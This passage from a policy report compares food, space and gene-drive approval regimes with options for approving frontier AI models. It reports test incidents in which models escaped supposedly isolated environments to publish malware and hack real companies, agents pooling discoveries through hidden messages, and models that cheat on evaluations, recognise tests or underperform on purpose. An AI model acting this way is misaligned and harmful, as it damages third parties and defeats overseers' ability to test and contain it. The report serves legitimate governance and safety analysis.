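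OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of about 141,000 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found, and it later found a fourth. In each, Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the main public registry for Python software, where it was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, before its launch on 5 February.

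Other developers had similar accidents. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company after a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The programmer Willison (2026) writes that Google later confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May.

Requiring approval at public release would not have stopped the two research models or the early Opus 4.6. The US framework would not have caught the OpenAI prototype either, because its review period comes before a release to partners and OpenAI had no release planned. Requiring approval before release could make such accidents more common, since the authority would want hacking tests for every application. Government testers can cause them too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by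 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. In that case the Institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

A case-by-case judgment before training probably would not have prevented these incidents. An application would have contained the developer's own expectations, and Anthropic says even its audits of finished models had not led it to expect misbehavior this severe. Better containment would probably have done more. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI's environment was supposed to be isolated, but its models got through by exploiting a flaw that nobody knew about. A containment standard therefore has to be written on the assumption that the model will try to break out of the test environment, and it should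 require someone to watch for such attempts during the test.

Every powerful model needs that kind of containment, so a standing rule can require it. *Certified Safe* suggests that a regulator could certify a data center in advance for models up to a given security level, based on how strong an attacker the center could keep out. The same method could cover test environments and internal use if inspectors also checked how well each site could contain a model. The regulator would approve each site once, and developers could then work there without applying separately for each experimental model. A Senate letter from August (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026) calls for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for tests of frontier models.

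Case-by-case approval would then start just before a company first gives outsiders, normally partners, access to a version. Extending access from partners to the public would be a material change because users would no longer be vetted, though much of the evidence from the first review would still apply. Releasing the weights would need a stricter process, perhaps with stages like those scientists propose for testing gene drives.

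The OpenAI incident also suggests how to test a version so that small changes don't require new approvals. The agents mainly responsible had used an exceptionally large amount of computation to reason about their tasks. Agents that were supposed to work separately also left each other messages on the software server, and they achieved far more by pooling their discoveries than one could have alone. Testing a single copy for an hour would have revealed little of this. The authority should instead test each version with many copies, powerful tools and runs that last for days, and write those limits into the approval. The developer could then freely add ordinary tools and customers, and would need a new approval only to exceed those limits.

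## Whether the reviewer can judge the risk

Running many copies of a model for days and then interpreting what they did takes money and skill. To judge any new activity, an authority needs a question that tests can answer, access to the product, staff who understand it, and evidence that the applicant doesn't control. EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, comes close to having all of these, although most of its evidence comes from the companies seeking approval.

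### How EFSA judges studies it did not run

EFSA has no laboratories. The applicant pays for the studies, and EFSA's published guidance explains what they should cover: how the company makes the food, what it contains, how much of it people will eat, how the body absorbs it, and whether it is toxic or likely to cause allergies. A panel of outside scientists, who must declare their interests, judges the results with help from EFSA's staff and then publishes an opinion with its reasons.

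The guidance breaks the question of safety into questions that experiments can answer. For toxicity, companies usually start by testing whether the food damages genes and by feeding it to rats for 90 days. Suppose the rats show no harm from eating 1,000 milligrams of a new protein per kilogram of body weight each day, and the people who eat the most of it would eat 4 milligrams per kilogram. The safe dose for rats is then 250 times what people would eat, which passes a common benchmark of 200. That benchmark allows a factor of ten in case people are more sensitive than rats, another ten for differences between people, and two because people may eat the food for much longer than 90 days.

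Whole foods are harder to test, because a rat cannot eat insect flour at 200 times a person's intake. Allergies are also hard to predict. In 2021 the panel judged dried yellow mealworms safe in the proposed uses but warned that people allergic to crustaceans or dust mites might react to them. The EU authorized the mealworms with a warning on the label.

The applicant's control over the studies is a more serious problem. If each study has a 20% chance of missing a real harm, a company that runs three and submits only the most favorable has a 49% chance of finding one that missed it. Since March 2021, EU law has made this much harder by requiring both the company and the laboratory to notify EFSA of any study meant to support an application before the study begins. If a notified study is missing and the company cannot justify leaving it out, the application is not valid. The company can then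 supply the results, but the omission can delay the application by six months. When there is a serious scientific dispute, the Commission can also ask EFSA to commission its own publicly funded study.

An AI developer can choose among results even more easily, because it can repeat a test a hundred times in an afternoon. Lawmakers could copy the EU's notification rule and require the developer to register the danger tests it plans to rely on and then report every result. The rule would have to exempt routine internal testing, or the authority would receive thousands of useless notices.

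### Borrowed experts

The Office of Space Commerce plans to rely on other agencies' experts. NASA has been docking spacecraft since the 1960s and the military tracks objects in orbit, so they can judge many of the dangers of a refueling mission. For activities nobody has tried, the Office expects to learn what to require from its first applications. This takes few resources, and it makes sense while there are only a few missions. But the first applicants can't know what the Office will ask of them, and what it learns from refueling a satellite may not help it review a factory on the Moon.

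A reviewer of frontier AI can borrow experts too. The NSA has experts in hacking, and the Energy Department's laboratories have experts in nuclear weapons. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out CAISI's official remit in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title is the center's new name. Under that remit, CAISI is to work with both the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. But weapons experts don't necessarily know how to elicit a model's full capabilities, so the reviewer still needs its own staff for that.

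Learning from early cases may work better for AI than for space. An office that certifies a few space missions a year learns slowly, while Anthropic alone launched 13 new versions in a little over ten months. An AI reviewer would get plenty of practice, and could learn from it if it kept records and the same people stayed long enough to use them.

### Who tests frontier models

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) are the main government bodies that publish tests of frontier models. CAISI runs unclassified tests, mostly of cyber, biological and chemical dangers, while the NSA is responsible for the classified benchmark.

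CAISI is very small for this job. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding this year at about $15 million, including a loan from a government technology fund, and the British institute's at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

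If OpenAI and Google launched new versions as often as Anthropic did, the three companies would launch about 45 a year. Even if CAISI spent all of its $15 million on reviewing them, it would have only about $330,000 per version.

AISI has over 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many people as CAISI, so CAISI probably has a few dozen. Those few are good, and include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models with human intentions. Recruitment is difficult even in London, where AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000). Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). CAISI has lost two directors since April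 and has no permanent one.

Neither body can force a developer to hand over a model. The British institute still gets early access to important models, and in April it was the only government organization outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos. It published results six days after Anthropic announced the model. But developers do not tell it how they train their best models. EFSA can ask a company how it makes its food, and a company that refuses to answer doesn't get approval.

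CAISI has recently published little about American models. Since June, NIST has listed CAISI assessments of three Chinese models, a guide to handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to one kind of danger test. Press reports that CAISI has stopped publishing are therefore slightly exaggerated, but NIST has listed no new assessment devoted to an American model. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, because other researchers build on it.

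The British institute publishes more, though it also keeps a lot of its research private. Transformer points out that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. That may partly reflect what CAISI was free to say. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model offline in June, but Transformer concludes that the tests hardly influenced the decision.

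The NSA's benchmark has no outside check either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch a mistake. It proposes giving the assessment to government-funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, with federal agencies keeping the final decision. Those centers don't depend on AI developers for money, and they have secure buildings, so they could examine secret tests that university scientists could not. They would be the nearest American equivalent to EFSA's panels.

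### The test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Customers could already use K3 online, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out four days before that date. It therefore resembled a review before an open-weight release, except that neither government could have blocked the release.

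One of the testers' two measures of hacking ability was ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and records how far the model gets toward a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

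The other test used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and tries to complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It can process up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The British institute (AISI) had used the same network in April for *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, so readers can compare the results of several models.

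| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Strongest US models by July | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The test separates strong models from weak ones, but ten attempts are too few to show that a model can't do something. If K3's true success rate is 10%, it had a 35% chance of failing all ten times, and a reviewer would then have recorded that it could not take over the network. At that rate, a reviewer would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. An attacker doesn't need a reliable model, because one that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries.

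The simulated network is also easier to attack than most important real ones because it has no defenders, no alarms that matter, and a route that its designers put there on purpose. The British institute wrote in April that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, which is what an approving authority most needs to know. The institute planned to build networks with active defenses, and an authority would need something similar before it could fairly refuse a model for being able to attack such systems.

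Finally, the testers switched off the safeguards on the American models, as testers of hacking ability usually do, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The results therefore compare the models' underlying abilities, but a decision to approve a closed model also depends on how well its safeguards work. Underlying ability is the better guide for open-weight models because people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong they are, as NIST (2026) notes in its account of GLM-5.2.

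### Which dangers the tests can measure

Hacking ability is the easiest danger to measure, because testers can check whether a model got into the system. Different testers also get similar results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model hacked about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model and placed them four to seven months behind the best closed models. This agreement is encouraging, but the two institutes work closely together and might make the same mistakes.

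Even these tests may make a model look weaker than it is if their budget is too low. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and Britain's AISI has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). That is a problem for a center with CAISI's budget. A model may also look stronger than it is because it cheats, for instance by finding the answer somewhere instead of breaking in. AISI has found cheating in all of its hacking tests, so someone has to read what the models did as well as their scores.

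Public tests have the further weakness that developers can train on the questions. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that in July NIST launched a platform that grades models on data that only NIST provides. But even a private test can't show which of the best models is more dangerous once they always complete it. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a version of Mythos that completed all of the British institute's simulated attacks.

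Biological and chemical dangers are harder to judge. A tester can see whether a model gives instructions for making a weapon, but not whether a reader could follow them. Researchers can measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model's help than without it. They can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they have to use a harmless substitute task, which may leave out the hardest part of making one. CAISI's guide to measuring uplift is still a draft, open for public comment until February 2027.

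Testing often finds weaknesses in safeguards but can rarely show that none remain. The New York Times reports that the British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that its attackers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. If the law required safeguards that nobody could break, no model would pass. The authority would instead have to decide how many hours of expert effort safeguards should withstand, much as a manufacturer rates a safe by how long a burglar would need to open it.

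The tests are weakest at predicting whether a model will do something harmful that nobody asked for. Suppose this happens once in 50,000 runs, which is about how often Anthropic found break-ins when it first searched the records of its hacking tests. The comparison is rough, because the rate must depend on how many of those runs had an internet connection. A reviewer who ran the model 1,000 times would have a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then ran the model a million times a day, the harmful behavior would occur about 20 times a day.

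Tests can reveal more about the risk if they give the model opportunities to misbehave. On 28 September, AISI published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI had begun releasing the model more than three weeks earlier. AISI may have told OpenAI sooner, but it published the finding too late for anyone outside the two organizations to use it in a decision about the launch.

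Some harms build up too slowly for any test before release to detect. The British institute has shown in experiments that chatbots can change people's political opinions. Those experiments measure the effect of a few conversations, but not the effect of millions of people talking to the same model for a year.

### What a pass is worth

Models may also detect that they are being tested, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) reports more signs of this than before. This matters most when reviewers want to know how a model tends to behave. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass the test and then misbehave in use.

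A reviewer could learn much less from a pass than it seems if some models recognize the test. Suppose one model in ten would seriously misbehave after release, and a test catches 90% of those and passes all the harmless ones. A pass then lowers the chance that a model would misbehave from 10% to about 1%. But if half of the harmful models recognize the test and behave well during it, a pass lowers the chance only to nearly 6%.

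A failed test is still informative when the model knows it is being tested, since a model that misbehaves anyway is unlikely to behave better in use. Reviewers should therefore treat failures as strong evidence against release and passes as much weaker evidence for it. Whether the model recognizes the test matters less when the reviewer is measuring hacking ability and the model is trying its best, but a model that deliberately did badly would make that result unreliable too.

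An AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, a problem EFSA does not face when it assesses a novel food. If a test makes a model look safer than it is for this reason, repeating the test will not correct the error. An authority reviewing AI models would need other kinds of evidence, such as records of how the model behaved when the developer used it internally for real work.

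### When approval produces knowledge

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval can produce knowledge as well as stop bad products, because the authority can use the results of required experiments to decide what to ask of the next applicant. But they warn that approval fits AI poorly in several ways: the product is hard to define, nobody can confidently list the possible harms, the harm may spread beyond the user, and many companies share responsibility for what a model does.

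Reviewers in 2026 could partly solve the problem of defining the product by reviewing a fixed version with fixed safeguards and limits on its tools, which is specific enough to test. The US framework moved in this direction with its request for models close to their public release. Open-weight models are the best-defined product on the day of release, because everyone gets the same file, but anyone can then retrain them, and tests of the original may no longer apply. In October AISI found that leaving dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight biology models was effective, but that the effect would not necessarily survive further training.

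Uncertainty about the harms has fallen a lot for hacking but not much elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell use the term Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, for cases in which nobody can give the odds of an outcome or even name all the outcomes. Hacking no longer fits that description very well, since testers can name the steps of an attack and count how many a model completes. Unauthorized behavior by models still fits it, as the developers didn't expect their models to attack other companies during tests. An authority can't require a study of a danger that neither it nor the applicant has thought of.

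The last two problems have hardly changed. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to the people it could harm and monitor them. When a model helps someone attack a hospital, the victims are people who never used it, and no trial can include them. A developer tests the model as supplied, but another company may connect it to a bank's payment system. The authority could forbid such uses when it approves the model, but it would then learn nothing about whether they were safe.

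Secrecy is a further problem, and it doesn't come from the technology. EFSA publishes its opinions, so a company preparing an application can see why others failed. In the United States, the framework's text is secret and the findings on American models mostly stay inside the government. Officials and the developer involved may learn from each review, but rivals and outside scientists learn almost nothing. Some test details have to remain secret, but an authority can still publish how many attempts it made, how much computing it used and what it concluded, as the Kimi K3 report did.

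### Whether power brings expertise

Supporters of approval can reply that the government doesn't need to be expert before it gets the power to refuse. Once a firm needs approval, it has to produce evidence, and the authority learns by judging it. The history of American drug regulation supports this argument. Until 1962, a company only had to show that a new drug was safe. Congress then required proof that drugs worked, and the FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved since 1938. By 1984, it had found 1,051 of the 3,443 products in that review not effective. Doctors had prescribed some of these drugs for decades, and the companies that sold them had little reason to look for unfavorable evidence.

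In 2026, Anthropic promised government evaluators early access and other help after the export controls had forced two of its models offline. It had long taken part in voluntary tests and may have wanted to do some of this anyway, but the timing suggests that compulsion got the government better access.

The drug example has a limit, because in 1962 researchers already knew how to find out whether a drug worked. British scientists had published a randomized trial of an antibiotic for tuberculosis in 1948, and the new law made companies use an existing method. AI testers have the beginnings of such a method for hacking, but not for a model's willingness to act without permission. A legal duty to prove good behavior could therefore produce a lot of paperwork without showing whether the model was safe. The FDA also had many years to review the older drugs, while a frontier model may have a successor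 within weeks.

The British institute shows that a government can build expertise without the power to refuse deployments. It has found more publicly reported weaknesses than CAISI, and the most obvious differences between the two are money and staff. But it depends on what developers choose to share, so it knows little about how they train their models. Approval power would mainly help a reviewer get access to such information, while its ability to understand that information would depend more on its budget.

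NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that Executive Order 14409 rejects an "FDA for AI" but orders the kind of benchmark that a mandatory system would require. If Congress created such a system, it should probably begin with hacking, where a reviewer could refuse a model based on results that another laboratory could check. For dangers that nobody can yet measure well, the law could require developers to run agreed studies and report all the results, without letting anyone treat a pass as proof that the model is safe.

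## Approval in stages when a release cannot be undone

When tests cannot show whether something is safe, an authority can approve a small release and use the results to decide on a larger one. This only works if the small release stays small. A few escaped mosquitoes with a gene drive could begin to change a whole wild population, so scientists who want to test gene drives have had to work out how late in the process they can still stop.

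### How a gene drive spreads

Most animals have two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and pass on one of them. A gene on only one copy therefore reaches about half of the offspring. The World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) describes several kinds of gene drive that raise this share. One kind, the homing drive, produces an enzyme that cuts the other chromosome at the matching spot. The cell repairs the cut by copying the chromosome that carries the drive, so both then carry it. When this happens in the cells that make eggs and sperm, almost every offspring inherits the drive.

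Suppose scientists release enough modified mosquitoes for a new gene to make up 1% of the copies at its spot in the population. Assume that mosquitoes mate at random and that the gene does not affect how many offspring they have. Under ordinary inheritance, the gene stays at about 1%. If it is a perfect drive, only mosquitoes with no copy of it can pass on a chromosome without it. So if *q* is the drive's share in one generation, its share in the next is

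*1 − (1 − q)²*

which is nearly double *q* while the drive is rare.

| Generation | Ordinary gene | Gene drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 4 | 1% | 15% |
| 6 | 1% | 47% |
| 8 | 1% | 92% |
| 10 | 1% | Over 99.9% |

Releasing a tenth as many mosquitoes would delay the takeover by only three or four generations.

Real drives sometimes fail to copy themselves, and many make their carriers less fertile. A rare drive grows each generation by a factor of about *2t(1 − s)*, where *t* is the share of a carrier's offspring that inherit it and *s* is the fraction of offspring a carrier loses because of it. For an ordinary gene, *t* is 0.5, so the gene becomes rarer if it reduces fertility. A drive with a *t* of 0.95 spreads unless it reduces its carriers' offspring by more than 47%. Scientists can therefore use a drive to spread a gene that damages fertility. According to Science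 News' *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?*, one such drive wiped out caged populations in eight to 12 generations. Wild mosquitoes live in scattered groups and vary more genetically, so a drive may spread more slowly among them or meet resistance.

Some drives are easier to contain. One family of designs spreads only if modified mosquitoes make up more than a threshold share of the population, probably at least a quarter, and dies out below it. Other designs split the drive into parts that separate over the generations until the drive stops working. The danger that a small trial becomes a full release applies mainly to drives with a low threshold or none.

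### The staged path for mosquitoes

The WHO guidance sets out four phases for modified mosquitoes, with a decision by the national authority before each move to the next:

1. **Laboratory.** Researchers study small groups and then larger caged populations indoors, to see whether the modification works and whether it does any harm.
2. **Confined trial.** They put the mosquitoes in a large outdoor cage, release a small number at an isolated site, or do both. They mainly want to know whether the mosquitoes behave as they did indoors.
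3. **Staged open release.** Researchers run a series of larger and longer trials. The later ones can measure whether fewer people catch the disease.
4. **Use and monitoring.** If the government adopts the mosquitoes as a public health tool, it keeps checking that they remain safe and effective.

At each decision, the authority considers the results so far, whether ethics committees have approved the work, and whether local communities accept it. It may require researchers to repeat a phase.

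This sequence suits mosquitoes whose modification dies out. For a low-threshold drive, the World Health Organization puts the strict safety decision much earlier, before the mosquitoes leave the indoor laboratory. If the target species lives nearby, even an outdoor cage counts as the first stage of release, because a torn net could let out enough mosquitoes to establish the drive. The authority therefore has to base its decision on laboratory results, data from the proposed site and mathematical models, without evidence of how the modified mosquitoes behave in the wild. After that, the separate phases merge into one expanding release.

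Ending a trial after a low-threshold drive has been released would stop the observation but not the spread, so the guidance warns against doing so without good cause after the first small release. It also suggests that, before releasing the first drive of this type, researchers consider testing a version that dies out. This test could show how the mosquitoes fare outdoors, but not how far a lasting drive would spread.

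The guidance reports a proposed safety standard for moving a gene drive to field testing. Developers would need a well-reasoned case that the modified mosquitoes will do no more harm to human health than unmodified ones, and no more harm to the ecosystem than other methods of mosquito control, such as insecticides. This standard is easier to assess than a requirement that nothing go wrong, and it accounts for the fact that refusing a release also leaves people exposed to harm.

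Researchers are also working on ways to switch a drive off, and some have succeeded in laboratory fruit flies. In *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, urge caution about relying on a second drive to reverse the first, because the reversal drive could have unintended effects of its own and might not repair the ecological damage.

### Why each drive gets its own assessment

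The effects of a gene drive depend on the species and the place. The National Academies expect the most harm from a drive in a native species that much of its ecosystem depends on. They expect less harm from a drive in an invasive species if a native species could take over its role. A regulator who approved "gene drives in rodents" as a class would miss this difference.

The report therefore endorses phased testing and adds a preparatory phase before the laboratory work. The National Academies' announcement of the findings, *Gene-Drive Modified Organisms Are Not Ready to Be Released Into Environment*, calls for a separate assessment before each field test or release. The recommended method traces how a release could lead to particular harms and estimates how likely each one is. As of May 2016, nobody had done such an assessment for a gene drive organism, and the main US guidelines for the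 method dealt mostly with toxic chemicals.

In 2020, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found that its guidelines for genetically modified insects were a sound basis for assessing gene drives but needed more detail in some areas. EFSA would still judge each modified insect case by case, comparing it with a suitable unmodified one.

International law tends toward the same approach. In 2018 campaigners asked the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity for a moratorium on gene drive releases. The parties instead agreed that governments should consider a release, even an experimental one, only after a sound case-by-case risk assessment and with measures in place to limit harm. Where appropriate, governments should also seek the consent of Indigenous peoples and local communities.

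The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Risk Assessment* (2024) records that members of the convention's biosafety agreement, the Cartagena Protocol, then set up a group of experts to write guidance for such assessments. Governments welcomed the guidance in Cali, Colombia, in 2024, and adopted further decisions on risk assessment and synthetic biology in Yerevan in October 2026. The Cali guidance is voluntary, and a country could follow it carefully and still approve a gene drive that its neighbors don't want.

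### How Burkina Faso changed its mind

Target Malaria is a research consortium led by Imperial College London, with core funding from the Gates Foundation and Coefficient Giving. It wants to shrink the populations of the mosquitoes that spread malaria in Africa, and planned to test strains without a gene drive before moving on to one with it. In July 2019 its partners in Burkina Faso released several thousand genetically modified males in the village of Bana. The males were sterile and had no gene drive, so they could not reduce malaria for long, but the release gave the researchers and regulators practice.

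Males of the second strain fathered mostly sons. The strain had no gene drive, so those sons would pass the modification on at the ordinary rate and it would fade from the population. The team had an unusually complete set of approvals. According to Target Malaria, the National Biosafety Agency issued a permit on 11 July 2025 and the environmental agency approved the project four days later. The health research ethics committee and the villages concerned also agreed. The team made one small release on 11 August.

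On 18 August the national authorities told the team to suspend all its work, and four days later the research ministry announced that it had ended the project nationwide. The same ministry supervised the biosafety agency that had issued the permit. Officials sealed the buildings where the team kept its mosquitoes and planned to destroy the remaining samples, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*.

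It is unclear how much safety influenced the decision. Local campaigners had strongly criticized the release. The African Centre for Biodiversity (2025), which opposes the project, accused it of intimidating villagers and said the regulators lacked staff and experience. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) described the halt as part of a wider campaign by the country's military rulers against nongovernmental organizations. Target Malaria says it followed the terms of its permits and has complied with national law since it began working there in 2012.

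In Burkina Faso, the consent of the agencies and the villages lasted only a few weeks, but the government could reverse its decision because the modification would disappear without new releases. If the mosquitoes had carried a low-threshold gene drive, officials who sealed the laboratory a week after the release might already have been too late. A permit for such a drive commits every later government, and possibly neighboring countries, to one agency's decision. The authority should therefore seek broader and more lasting political support than it would need for sterile males.

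Target Malaria still works in Uganda with strains that have no gene drive, but plans no releases there, according to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*. Scientists in Tanzania have developed mosquitoes that could carry a gene drive against the malaria parasite and have tested them in containment. As of March 2026, nobody had released gene drive mosquitoes in the wild, according to Target Malaria's *Common questions about gene drive, answered* (2026), and no other engineered gene drive organism is known to have been released. Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials in an African country by 2030.

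### Judging each case or stopping them all

The dispute over a moratorium reached the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) in October 2025. Its members, which include governments, conservation groups and Indigenous peoples' organizations, voted at a congress in Abu Dhabi on Motion 133, which called for a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. The motion, *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (IUCN, 2025), describes such engineering as irreversible, with unforeseeable effects that may cross borders uncontrollably.

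The motion lost by one vote, according to GMWatch (2025), which campaigns against genetic engineering. But members adopted Motion 87, a policy on using synthetic biology in conservation. Revive & Restore, an American group that promotes genetic tools for conservation, reports in *Innovation Wins* (2025) that 88% voted for it. With margins that different, many members probably voted for both motions, perhaps because they wanted a policy for assessing these organisms and also a pause on releasing them.

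Supporters of a moratorium can point out that a case-by-case system has to be right every time. If each approval carried a 2% chance of a serious, irreversible mistake, ten approvals would carry an 18% chance of at least one. Their complaints about Burkina Faso's regulators strengthen this concern, because the countries where malaria is worst often have the least money for a thorough review.

The main argument against a moratorium is the harm of doing nothing. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, and Africa accounts for 95% of the burden. Insecticides and medicines are both becoming less effective. Think Global Health argues that only field trials in Africa can show whether a gene drive works there, so a moratorium with no end date would block the evidence that could justify lifting it. The article still accepts part of the critics' case. It calls for independent African institutions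 to run the trials, so that developers do not judge their own products, and raises the question of what happens if the mosquitoes enter a country that never consented.

The case for a moratorium is strong for low-threshold gene drives but weak for genetically engineered wild species in general. A ban on all engineered wild species would also cover sterile males, which die out on their own and whose release gives regulators experience at little risk. A ban limited to low-threshold drives would change little for now, since no project is ready to release one, but it might matter a great deal by 2030.

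### What an AI developer can take back

A company that runs a model on its own servers can widen access in steps and reverse any of them, as the limited previews of June 2026 showed. Testing inside the company, which a standing containment rule can cover, corresponds to the laboratory phase. Selected partners get access next, then the public. Taking the model offline prevents further misuse of it, as long as nobody has stolen the weights. It won't recover data stolen with the model's help, and it hurts customers who have built products on the model.

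The power to withdraw a model can decide whether a release is worth approving. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being harmless and bringing benefits of $10 million a month, and a 10% chance of doing $100 million of net harm a month. Everyone would learn which it is after one month, and people would otherwise use it for 20. If the developer can withdraw the model, the expected value of release in millions of dollars is

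*0.9 × 20 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 × 100 = 170*

If the developer has published the weights and cannot withdraw them, the harm continues for all 20 months:

*0.9 × 20 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 × 100 = −20*

On these numbers, an authority should approve the hosted model and refuse to let the developer publish its weights.

Sharing a model's weights with even a few outsiders risks a wider release, much as an outdoor cage risks an escape, which is why the WHO treats the cage as a release. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers. Within about two weeks someone posted them on a public forum, and anyone could download them. The strict decision about a model's weights should therefore come before they leave the developer's control, even if the first recipients are trustworthy.

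The US framework of August 2026 does nearly the reverse, since it covers only closed models. A practical reason is that the most capable models are closed, so new dangers tend to appear there first. But an American developer would face less scrutiny for publishing a frontier model's weights than for releasing a closed model, even though only the publication of weights can't be undone.

A better rule would require a period of hosted use before a developer publishes the weights, much as the WHO suggests first trying mosquitoes whose modification dies out. Reviewers could learn from that period how customers use the model and how people try to misuse it. It would not reveal what happens when someone retrains the model, so reviewers would have to test that themselves by removing the safeguards and training it further on dangerous tasks. If the results were bad, the developer could keep selling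 access to the hosted version.

### Where the comparison fails

A published model doesn't sustain itself as a gene drive does, because people have to copy it, although copying can be much faster than breeding. Most users move to better models within a year or two, and websites can stop offering an old one. Publication is still irreversible where it matters most, because a criminal can keep a private copy for as long as it remains useful.

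A low-threshold gene drive has to spread to work, so a government that wants the benefit must eventually accept the irreversible step. A hosted AI model, by contrast, can deliver most of the benefits without anyone publishing its weights. Open weights do offer more, because researchers can study the model's inner workings and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company. An authority can weigh those extra benefits against the extra danger, rather than choose between publishing the weights and having no model at all.

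Small trials also reveal less about AI than about mosquitoes. Mosquitoes on an isolated island behave roughly as they do elsewhere, but a bank or software company testing a model as a trusted partner does not use it as a criminal would. A preview among vetted partners can therefore go perfectly and still provide almost no evidence about deliberate misuse by the public. It may reveal more about accidents, such as a model deleting files or taking unrequested actions. To learn about misuse, the authority would have to rely on skilled testers who play the attacker, and then on careful monitoring as access widens.

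The largest difference is competition. If a regulator refuses a gene drive, the wild mosquitoes stay as they are unless another project releases one, which few laboratories could do. Refusing to let a company publish a model's weights may only delay the harm, since Chinese open models are just months behind the best closed ones at hacking. In the example above, if an equally dangerous open model would appear after six months anyway, refusing publication would avoid an expected loss of $6 million instead of $20 million.

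An authority could deal with this by adapting the WHO's comparative standard and asking whether the weights would be more dangerous than those anyone can already download. That would let ordinary open models through with little delay. But small increases in danger could add up, as they can with updates, because each approved model would become part of the baseline for the next.

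## How long approval takes and what delay costs

Nobody benefits from a new product during its review, even if it is eventually approved. Legal deadlines, such as the EU's 17 months for a novel food, are a poor guide to how long people wait.

### How long novel foods take

*Analysis of trends and allergenicity risk assessments in novel food approvals* (Yue, Verhoeckx and colleagues, 2025) covers the 117 approvals the EU granted from 2018 through 2023. The 61 approvals for new foods took an average of 35.7 months from application to authorization, about twice the 17 months set by law. The average fell to about 25 months in 2020 but rose again to 38 by 2023. Foods with a tradition of use outside the EU took 18.7 months, though their route is supposed to take about ten.

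Le Bloch, Rouault and colleagues (2025), in *The novel food evaluation process delays access to food innovation*, examined how time was spent on 292 applications made between 2018 and 2024. They measured the wait up to EFSA's published opinion, which comes before the Commission and the member states decide.

| Stage | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
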